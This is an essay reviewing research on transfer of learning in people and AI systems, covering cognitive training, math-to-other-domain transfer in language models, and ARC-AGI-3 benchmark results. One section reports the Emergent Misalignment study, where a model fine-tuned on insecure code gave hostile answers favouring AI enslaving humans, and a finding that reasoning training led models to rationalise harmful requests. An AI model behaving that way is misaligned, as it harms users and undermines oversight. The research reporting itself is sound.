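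Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but a large force would set off the mines on them, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together.

The table gives results from three of the experiments, counting partly correct solutions. In the last two, students had memorised the story for what they thought was a memory test.

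| What the students had | Solved the tumour problem |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The story in front of them, and a suggestion to use it | 76% of 47 |
| Three memorised stories, one of them relevant, and a hint that one might help | 92% of 12 |
| The same three stories, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| Only the relevant story, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| The same 17 students, after a hint | 76% |

The students who got no hint remembered the general's story as well as those who did. Two of the three who succeeded without a hint gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 made the connection. The groups were small, but Pedone (2001) reports similar results for these experiments and a 1983 follow-up combined. About 10% of people solved the problem unaided, about 30% solved it after reading the story, and roughly another 50% solved it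 after getting the hint.

People can therefore apply a solution from warfare to a problem in medicine, but they often don't notice that they already know one. The hint only told students where to look for the solution, without explaining how the problems matched, and outside a laboratory there is usually nobody to give such a hint.

Analogies can also mislead. In a further experiment, students had to invent their own plan for the general, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of these 24 then suggested spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with three of the other 21 students. Spreading out the treatment would not work because each dose would affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

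### How far is far?

The fortress and tumour problems have very different subjects, but the test resembled the lesson in most other ways. The students read both texts in one session and worked on both in writing. Transfer would be much harder for someone who heard the story at school and needed it in a hospital twenty years later.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, therefore classify transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what a person transfers, such as whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, and whether the person has to recall it unprompted. The other six concern the change of context:

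- the field of knowledge
- the physical place
- the time that has passed
- the purpose, such as schoolwork or play
- the social setting, such as working alone or in a group
- the form of the task, such as writing or speaking

This helps to explain why researchers disagree so much about transfer. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some find it very hard to demonstrate, while others think it is everywhere if one knows where to look. They may be looking at different dimensions of transfer. Barnett and Ceci find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but they note that many important conditions remain untested and think it misguided to estimate a single effect size for all far transfer.

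### Chess, music and memory training

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. The training included chess, music, video games and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People hope such programmes will strengthen general abilities, which would then help with schoolwork or a job.

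The effects below are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.25 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and an effect of 0.03 to about the 51st. An "active" control group does another demanding activity, so that its members also expect to improve. The last column also corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results.

| Training, and what the tests measured | All control groups | Active control groups | Active, corrected |
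|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory, on reasoning, language and so on | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Music, on other abilities and schoolwork | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess, on other abilities and schoolwork | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Memory training improves performance on similar memory tasks, but the gains on other tasks almost vanish when the control group also does something demanding. Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found that children's gains on memory tasks were proportional to how similar the tested task was to the trained one. This is roughly what Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict.

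Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive training*, call the lack of far transfer from training "an invariant of human cognition" and advise researchers to stop looking for far transfer. Paap, Majoubi and colleagues, in *Bilingualism, like other types of brain training, does not produce far transfer*, extend the conclusion to the supposed mental benefits of speaking two languages.

The word "invariant" is too strong. The working memory result is based on 70 samples with active controls, but the chess result is based on three, and its margin of error is −0.15 to 0.25. The analysis also covers only effects measured at the end of training, which usually lasted weeks or months.

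The result for music is in dispute. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalysed the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and found a significant effect. It objects that Sala and Gobet removed near-transfer results from one set of comparisons but not the other. Other researchers argued that active and passive control groups give much the same results. Gobet and Sala reply that those researchers counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far. The reply seems reasonable, since a control group's expectations matter less when the trained group has learned something directly useful for the test.

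### What a year of school does

The strongest evidence that learning does transfer between domains comes from schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The gains appeared in every broad category of ability examined and lasted across the lifespan.

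Cleverer children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing pupils with leavers would prove little about the effect of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used three kinds of study that address this. Some took account of people's earlier test scores. Some used changes in the law that forced a whole age group to stay in school longer. Others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of teaching.

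The gain is 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations a year on the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. This is far more than chess or memory training achieves, and it shows that experience can improve performance on a broad range of tests.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from transfer between domains. A school year includes reading, arithmetic, science and a lot of practice at sitting still and answering questions on paper, and intelligence tests draw on most of these. A pupil could improve on the vocabulary test from English lessons and on the number test from mathematics lessons, without either subject helping the other. To find out, researchers would have to give some pupils an extra year of a single subject and test them on the others.

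### Do other animals have general intelligence?

In 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the case for general intelligence in other species. Much of the evidence has the same form as the evidence for *g* in people. In some studies of rodents and primates, individuals that did well on one task tended to do well on others. They favoured the "cultural intelligence" explanation, that general intelligence evolved where young animals could learn useful skills from others.

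Buskell (2017), in *Domains of generality*, replied that the review used "general intelligence" in several non-equivalent senses, and that one can't judge the evolutionary explanation without knowing which sense it is meant to explain.

This objection matters because evidence for one sense may not be evidence for another. Suppose mice that learn mazes quickly also quickly learn which smell leads to food. The correlation might exist because nervous mice do badly at everything, so it wouldn't show that mice use the same reasoning for both problems. Conversely, if every member of a species could solve every task equally well, there would be no differences between individuals and so no *g* factor, however flexible the animals were.

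Nor, as with *g* in people, do such correlations show that practice in mazes helps a mouse to learn smells.

### Are people less general than they seem?

One could conclude from the human experiments that people have only separate, specialised skills. On this view, an accountant who also plays the violin and speaks Greek learned each skill through its own years of practice, and would have no particular advantage in learning a fourth.

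This doesn't fit well with how readily people pick up new activities. Sala and colleagues suggest a better explanation for why some people excel in several fields. These people take in and process information faster than others, so they learn each field quickly, but learning the first doesn't help with the second. On this view, human intelligence is general because people use the same abilities to learn across domains, such as memory, attention and copying others, and practice in one domain leaves those abilities mostly unchanged.

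Nearly everyone in these experiments could already talk, read and count, so they weren't learning entirely from scratch. People learned these skills too, and they help with almost everything that comes later. Someone who can read can learn chess, first aid or company law from a book. The experiments can't detect this benefit, because the control group can read as well. They measure what a few weeks of chess or memory exercises add to an education that both groups already have.

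Most of these studies also measure how well people do on a new task straight after training, rather than how quickly they then learn it. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who wanted pupils to be able to "learn for themselves" after leaving. A school could achieve this even if its former pupils did no better than other new starters on their first day in a job, as long as they caught up with experienced colleagues sooner.

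People therefore do poorly on a test of generality that requires a specialised skill to help in a distant domain. They would probably do much better on a test of how fast they become competent in a new domain, using everything they already know. A fair comparison between people and any other system would have to use the same test for both.

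## Does training in one domain improve AI systems in others?

Researchers can run cleaner experiments on transfer with AI systems than with people, because they can copy a system, train one copy in one domain, and test both copies in another.

But like people, most of these systems have already learned about many subjects before an experiment begins. Large language models are pretrained on text about nearly every subject, so a domain that researchers leave out of the experiment's training may not be new to the model.

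DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, was a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Because it had been trained on all of these, its range didn't show that learning one task had helped with another. Still, Nando de Freitas, who worked on Gato, wrote that "the game is over", and the system convinced some researchers that only more scale was needed to reach general AI.

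### How to measure transfer

One way to measure transfer is to train a system in every available domain except one, then compare its performance in the remaining domain with that of a copy without that training.

Researchers can also compare learning curves. Suppose a system needs 10,000 examples to reach a certain score in a new domain when it starts from scratch, but only 2,000 when it has already trained in other domains. The earlier training saved 8,000 examples. With either method, researchers should also check for negative transfer, where training in one domain makes the system worse in others.

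*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on English text and then on Python, a programming language, with models trained on Python alone. One model with 40 million parameters (adjustable values) was trained on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python. A model of the same size trained only on Python would have needed roughly a thousand times as much of it to do equally well. The paper calls this extra Python "effective data transferred".

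When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted their results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python the model actually trained on after the English text.
- N is the number of parameters.
- k, α and β are constants. For English to Python they were 19,000, 0.18 and 0.38.

In the example above, D_F is 2,000 and D_T is 8,000. The formula implies that a model ten times larger benefits 2.4 times as much from its earlier training on English. Ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by only 1.5, so the relative benefit of training on English shrinks as Python becomes plentiful. With enough Python, the smallest models trained on English first did worse than models that had never been trained on English.

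The formula is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from small models and one target domain. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a "transfer gap" to this approach, which is the shortfall that remains no matter how much pretraining a model gets.

Hernandez and colleagues also worried that their English text might contain some Python. Before any deliberate training on Python, their larger models did about as well as if they had been trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers called this equivalent amount the effective data, and they mixed in another 0.3% of Python to test whether stray code explained it. If it had explained the whole effect, the effective data should have doubled, but it grew 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the effect was transfer. This seems reasonable, but each added character raised the effective data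 by about 3.5 characters, so a little stray Python may have helped more than its quantity suggests.

### From mathematics to science and code

Most recent experiments start from mathematics, because a computer can easily check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems only.

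One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means it practised reproducing worked solutions, here from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct final answers. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
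| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies got better at science, but the one trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal states and its choice of words much less, which may be why it did less damage.

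They also calculated a "transferability index", the average proportional gain outside mathematics divided by the average proportional gain within it. For reinforcement learning, the index on other reasoning tasks was about 80%, but it would be about 15% without the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start.

Later experiments cast doubt on the contrast between the two methods. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similarly weak transfer when they trained a model on 20,000 worked solutions in a single pass. When they used eight passes, its scores outside mathematics often fell at first, but then recovered and exceeded their starting values. By the end, its programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its science score from 44.1% to 63.3%.

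The two methods had also used different amounts of training material. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that, in a similar comparison, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one solution. When they gave supervised fine-tuning as many attempts, including wrong ones, it did as well as reinforcement learning outside mathematics.

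Other studies found that reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred little or not at all to other domains. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), the first 100 steps of training raised mathematics scores by 1.74 percentage points and lowered scores in other domains by 0.31, and the gap widened with more training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that models improved marginally in programming and science, and that larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

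### Did the models learn mathematics or how to answer?

Higher scores in another domain don't prove that mathematical knowledge carried over. Hou and colleagues' model gained 8.2 points on mathematics tests and an average of 10 points across 12 other tests. If it had mainly learned mathematics, its mathematics scores would probably have risen more than the others. Three tests on which it initially scored very low account for about eight of the 10 points.

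On one of the three, MMLU-Pro, its score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Questions have up to ten options, so the first score is no better than guessing. The model was probably getting many answers right but not giving them in the form the marking program expected. A copy given supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below guessing, which is hard to explain in any other way. Learning to finish an answer properly is useful, but people don't usually count it as transfer from mathematics.

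A good control is to train a copy of the model on something other than mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used ordinary chat requests, with a second model judging the replies. The gains in mathematics and programming were nearly as large as those from reinforcement learning on mathematics. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from practice at producing good answers of any kind, using knowledge the model already has.

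Ren and colleagues found evidence that more than format can transfer between domains. They trained a model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The solutions included long passages of trying things, noticing mistakes and going back. The model's science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. Training on solutions to varied mathematics problems, with such passages removed, raised the scores only to 48.3% and 40.3%.

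A toy game contains hardly any science, so the useful part of the training was probably the habit of checking and backtracking. This is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's finding that practice transfers when two tasks share elements. But weaker models trained on the same kind of material produced longer answers and gained little or got worse.

### Games kept out of training

DeepMind's SIMA agents follow instructions in video games, using the same screen image and controls as a human player. For the first version, in 2024, DeepMind trained agents on all but one of its games and tested them on the one left out. On average, they did nearly as well as an agent trained only on that game.

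*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor to SIMA built on Gemini, DeepMind's large language model. Its developers kept two games out of the agent's training: Minecraft, in which players dig up materials and build things with them, and ASKA, a survival game. The new agent did much better than the first SIMA in both. Based on examples of its play, the developers suggest that it is approaching the level of someone new to such a complex game.

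Minecraft was less new to Gemini than it would be to that person, because the web is full of guides to it and a model trained on web text can learn how to make a pickaxe before it plays. ASKA is a better test because it is less famous, but it shares many conventions with other survival games. The comparison with the first SIMA also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from practising other games and how much came from starting with Gemini. Separating the two would require testing the same Gemini model in both games without the practice.

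### Instructions that agents write for themselves

An AI agent can also store what it has learned as text. A "skill" is about a page of instructions that developers give the model at the start of a task, without changing the model. If a skill contains generally useful advice, it should help in domains other than the one it came from.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillComposer*, trained a small model to write, merge and improve skills. For customer service, they trained it only on retail tasks, then tested it on airline and telecom tasks. The model started with a library of skills in one version and with none in the other.

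| Who wrote the skills | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 68.8 | 93.1 |
| Untrained model, with a library | 77.5 | 93.8 |
| Retail-trained model, with a library | 82.5 | 95.6 |
| Untrained model, no library | 80.0 | 96.3 |
| Retail-trained model, no library | 78.8 | 98.1 |

Most of the rise from 68.8 to 82.5 on airline tasks, which the paper presents as generalisation across domains, also appears when an untrained model writes the skills. The retail training itself raised the score by 5 points with a library and lowered it by 1.2 without one. In both versions, the model revised its skills after attempting the task it was about to be scored on, so the airline domain was not held out in the usual sense. The scores also come from the best round of revision, which favours lucky rounds.

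In a separate test, training only on agent tasks raised the programming score from 81.4 to 82.9, while training on programming raised it to 84.0. This is better evidence that learning to write skills in one domain helps in another, although the effect is small.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, examined three programs that try to improve a skill by repeatedly editing it and keeping edits that seem to help. The programs started with a sensible hand-written skill. On new tasks in their own domains, the 16 edited skills scored on average 0.1 points higher than the original. The researchers also moved six of the edited skills from computer-terminal work to business workflows or vice versa, and five of those scored 2.5 to 9.3 points lower than the original.

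This is weak evidence against transfer. The researchers ran each moved skill only once, and the terminal test has just 18 tasks, so a single task is worth more than 5 points. The edits had also barely helped on the tasks they were made for, so there was little improvement to transfer.

One of the three programs was SkillOpt, for which Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) had reported much better results in *SkillOpt*. Its skills raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on their six benchmarks by 23.5 points, and kept some of their value when transferred. The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues compared SkillOpt with having no skill. When Zhou and colleagues started one of their models from a three-word skill on business workflows, SkillOpt added 18.3 points, but this only brought the model to the level it reached when started from the hand-written skill. Yang and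 colleagues also tested transfer mostly between models or between programs that run them. Their one test on different material went from one set of mathematics problems to another.

### Domains that pretraining missed

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained each copy of a model on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and data tables. They then tested every copy in all six.

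Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other domains, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only after training in those domains. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which covered a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three. On their account, almost any practice at reasoning helped the model use what it had already learned in the first three domains, but it still had to learn the others. The pattern was similar in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

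*When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that logic and puzzles gained little from training in other domains, and proposed the same explanation. The order of training mattered too. Training on mathematics before science raised the science score by 2.5 points compared with training on science alone, while training on mathematics after science lowered it by 12.9.

The explanation is plausible, but both studies had to guess how much of each domain the model had already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue built their own pretraining data for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), so they didn't have to guess. They trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems that could have the same structure but different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

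During pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 steps in one kind of story, but only the easiest two-step problems in another. The researchers varied the share of these easy problems, then used reinforcement learning on an equal mix of both kinds of story. The models still failed at the second kind if it had made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but learned to solve even its 20-step problems if it had made up 1%.

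Even a story that was absent from pretraining appeared in half of the later training, so this wasn't a test of an entirely unseen domain. In one way that makes the failure more striking, because the models could already do the arithmetic and were practising the new story. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that a model sometimes produces, and these models may have produced almost none.

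*Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) reports the cleanest test of how transfer varies with novelty. The models were small, with about a million parameters, and were trained from scratch, so they had no prior knowledge from the internet. Each "world" was a type of puzzle on a 6 × 6 grid in which, as in sudoku, every row and column had to contain each number once. Each world added two to four rules from a pool of 49, such as "the main diagonal contains only odd numbers".

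Some models received a coded description of the extra rules, others received two solved puzzles to infer the rules from, and a third group got only the puzzle. The table gives the percentage of puzzles with every cell correct.

| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
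| Rules never paired in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, but its parts had occurred together | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule, and some parts had never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

Each rule has parts, such as its type and whether it applies to rows or columns. Suppose a model has learned rules that link two rows, such as "each number in row 6 is three more than the one above it in row 1", where counting returns to 1 after 6. It has also learned other types of rule for columns. A rule that links two columns would then combine familiar parts in a way that is new to the model.

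In that situation, models given a correct description did worse than models given no information, apparently because they had come to rely on descriptions and had never been trained to work out rules from the grid. When Gangloff and Hůla hid the description in half of the training puzzles, the score rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, above the 52.1% for models given no information.

These worlds are all closely related, so success in them could be called generalisation within a single domain. That makes the sharp fall in the last row more informative, because even a small departure from the training could make the models fail. But the researchers tested only one design of tiny model, and a large language model might handle the same puzzles differently.

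Once pretraining is accounted for, training in one domain helps most in domains the model already knows something about. It can improve how the model lays out an answer, checks its work and uses its knowledge. When a domain is new to the model, the immediate gains are much smaller, and performance sometimes gets worse. The best evidence of transfer into an almost unseen domain is still Hernandez and colleagues' work on English and Python, which measured how much faster the models learned.

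This pattern may not hold for the strongest current models. The experiments that controlled pretraining used very small models, and most of the others used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

### When unwanted behaviour transfers

Fine-tuning in one domain can also cause unwanted behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no such answers.

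Two controls help to explain the result. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The second control used the same insecure code as the original experiment, so the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions. The behaviour was probably not new to the model, because pretraining text contains plenty of malicious characters, and the fine-tuning may have made it more likely to act like one of them.

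Even harmless training material can have unwanted effects. Ren and colleagues found that training on long worked solutions in mathematics made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A model's reasoning about a request would lead it to comply, for example by concluding that the purpose was educational. The effect was much smaller when the researchers removed the long reasoning from the solutions, so the same reasoning habit that had helped with science and programming also seems to have weakened the models' refusals.

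## How efficiently do AI systems learn tasks they have never met?

Testers can measure learning directly by giving a system a task that nothing prepared it for and recording how much practice it needs. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) puzzles for this purpose in 2019, when he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. When the third and latest version came out in March 2026, the best AI models scored less than 1%, and by November one model had scored 100%.

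### Puzzles made of coloured squares

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. A hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The rules involve only things people understand from early childhood, such as objects, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside.

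The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes progress on the first two versions of the benchmark. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but uses rules with several steps, so an average puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. That year's competition winner solved 24% of the private puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 each according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

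Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. ARC puzzles use a number for each colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt did not include the name ARC-AGI or the colour code. The model's reasoning still correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta.

The foundation concluded that the model's training had included plenty of ARC material. It believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained their models on so many puzzles in this format that the models hardly need to adapt to a new one. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times.

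The colour code is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC puzzles, which isn't surprising, since many are on the web. It doesn't show that the model had practised on millions of imitations, or how much of its score came from practice. But Chollet's measure divides skill by prior knowledge and experience. If people outside the company don't know how much experience a model has had, they can't tell from a high score how efficiently it learns.

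### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small, handmade video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

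Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", because a player who knew them would have a head start. They also ran a program that pressed keys at random for a million steps, to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

The foundation published only 25 of the games. It uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. It reserves the remaining 55 for its competition.

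The designers also needed to tell whether two games were really different, which is the problem of where one domain ends and another begins. They wrote a program to solve each game, then looked for a single program that solved both. If that program was at least 50% shorter than the first two combined, they treated the games as too similar.

Suppose two games each need a 400-line solution. They count as too similar only if one program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both. If the two solutions share 300 lines, a combined program needs those 300 plus 100 for each game, or 500, so the games count as distinct. The rule is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the games, but it allows a lot of overlap. A system that had mastered one of these games could reuse three-quarters of its solution in the other.

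### Counting actions

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two completed. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people as a group, but many individuals failed particular games.

For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. Excluding those who got stuck makes the baseline harder to match than a typical tester's performance. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

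A system's score for a level is:

score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the system took)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The foundation stops the test at five times the baseline to save money. Later levels have more weight. Extra credit for beating the baseline is capped, so no game can contribute more than 100%.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think for an hour between moves without losing points. A model that gets full marks has therefore learned from about as little experience of the game as a successful human player, however much computing it used.

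### From below 1% to full marks

To play a game, a model needs a "harness", the software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The "provider adapter" harness uses the model developer's own features, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets long.

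The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The standard-harness scores for October and November are from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the competition results (Faisal, 2026).

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
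| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | | 99.1% (harness not stated) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't name the harness for the two marked scores in its list of results. They probably come from the provider adapter, because ARC Prize lists the adapter scores for the Astra models and Gemini 4 Argon.

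After GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that these scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in less than two months.

The early failures were often failures to learn from the game itself. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models' play. The models often identified what a key did but not why that mattered. They also treated the new games as old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply, which is an example of negative transfer. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using an incorrect rule for what clicking did. It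 kept using that rule and never recovered on the second level, where the real rule mattered.

GPT-6 Astra kept much better notes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. ARC Prize also tested it with a third harness, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one to fight guards and another to predict where patrols would go. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

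### What should a model be allowed to remember?

The argument about harnesses began in July, with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

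ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and provides all the information needed to win. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with these conditions. Since September it has said it will publish scores from both harnesses.

The standard harness is reasonable for comparing models with one another. OpenAI has the better argument about comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person with severe memory loss might do badly at the same games without being any worse at reasoning. The provider adapter also contains no advice about the games.

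Harnesses built for the games are harder to justify as tests of a model. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a score of about 99% on the public games in July, using a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, then ran Claude Fable 5 on any game where Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and kept the better result.

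These scores show that models could play the games months before they did well with the standard harness. But people had supplied the method of investigation, and finding a good method is part of what the games are meant to test.

### The December competition

ARC Prize also runs an annual competition in which teams must publish their code and run their systems without internet access. This rules out commercial models such as Astra. Each team builds its own harness, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

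Faisal reports the results of the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, which ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody won that contest's $700,000 grand prize.

High scores can take a lot of engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. It uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder had to compress heavily to fit on the card. The system tests a guess about a game's rules with a few actions, then saves the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It doesn't change the model's parameters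 during the games, so everything it learns about a game is in its notes and files. Frieder found that no single component explained the score.

A team that spends months preparing for one kind of game has done some of the system's learning, so the competition is a poor measure of how a general system handles an unfamiliar task. It is better evidence that such skill no longer requires a large company's computers.

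### Efficient in what?

GPT-6 Astra, run with the provider adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

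People were much more cost-efficient than Astra. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, so a completed game cost about $18. This comparison is a little unfair to Astra, because it completed nearly every game and people often failed. If only two people in ten complete a game, each success takes five attempts on average and costs about $69, which is still less than a quarter of Astra's cost per game.

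Higher reasoning settings didn't always cost more. With the standard harness, Astra's run at its highest reasoning setting cost about $26,000 and scored 62.7%, while the run with reasoning switched off cost almost $50,000 and scored 35.2%. Each move costs money, and a model that has learned how a game works needs fewer moves.

Prices also change quickly. At the fourfold yearly fall that Genewein and colleagues estimate, Astra's $315 would become about $79 in a year.

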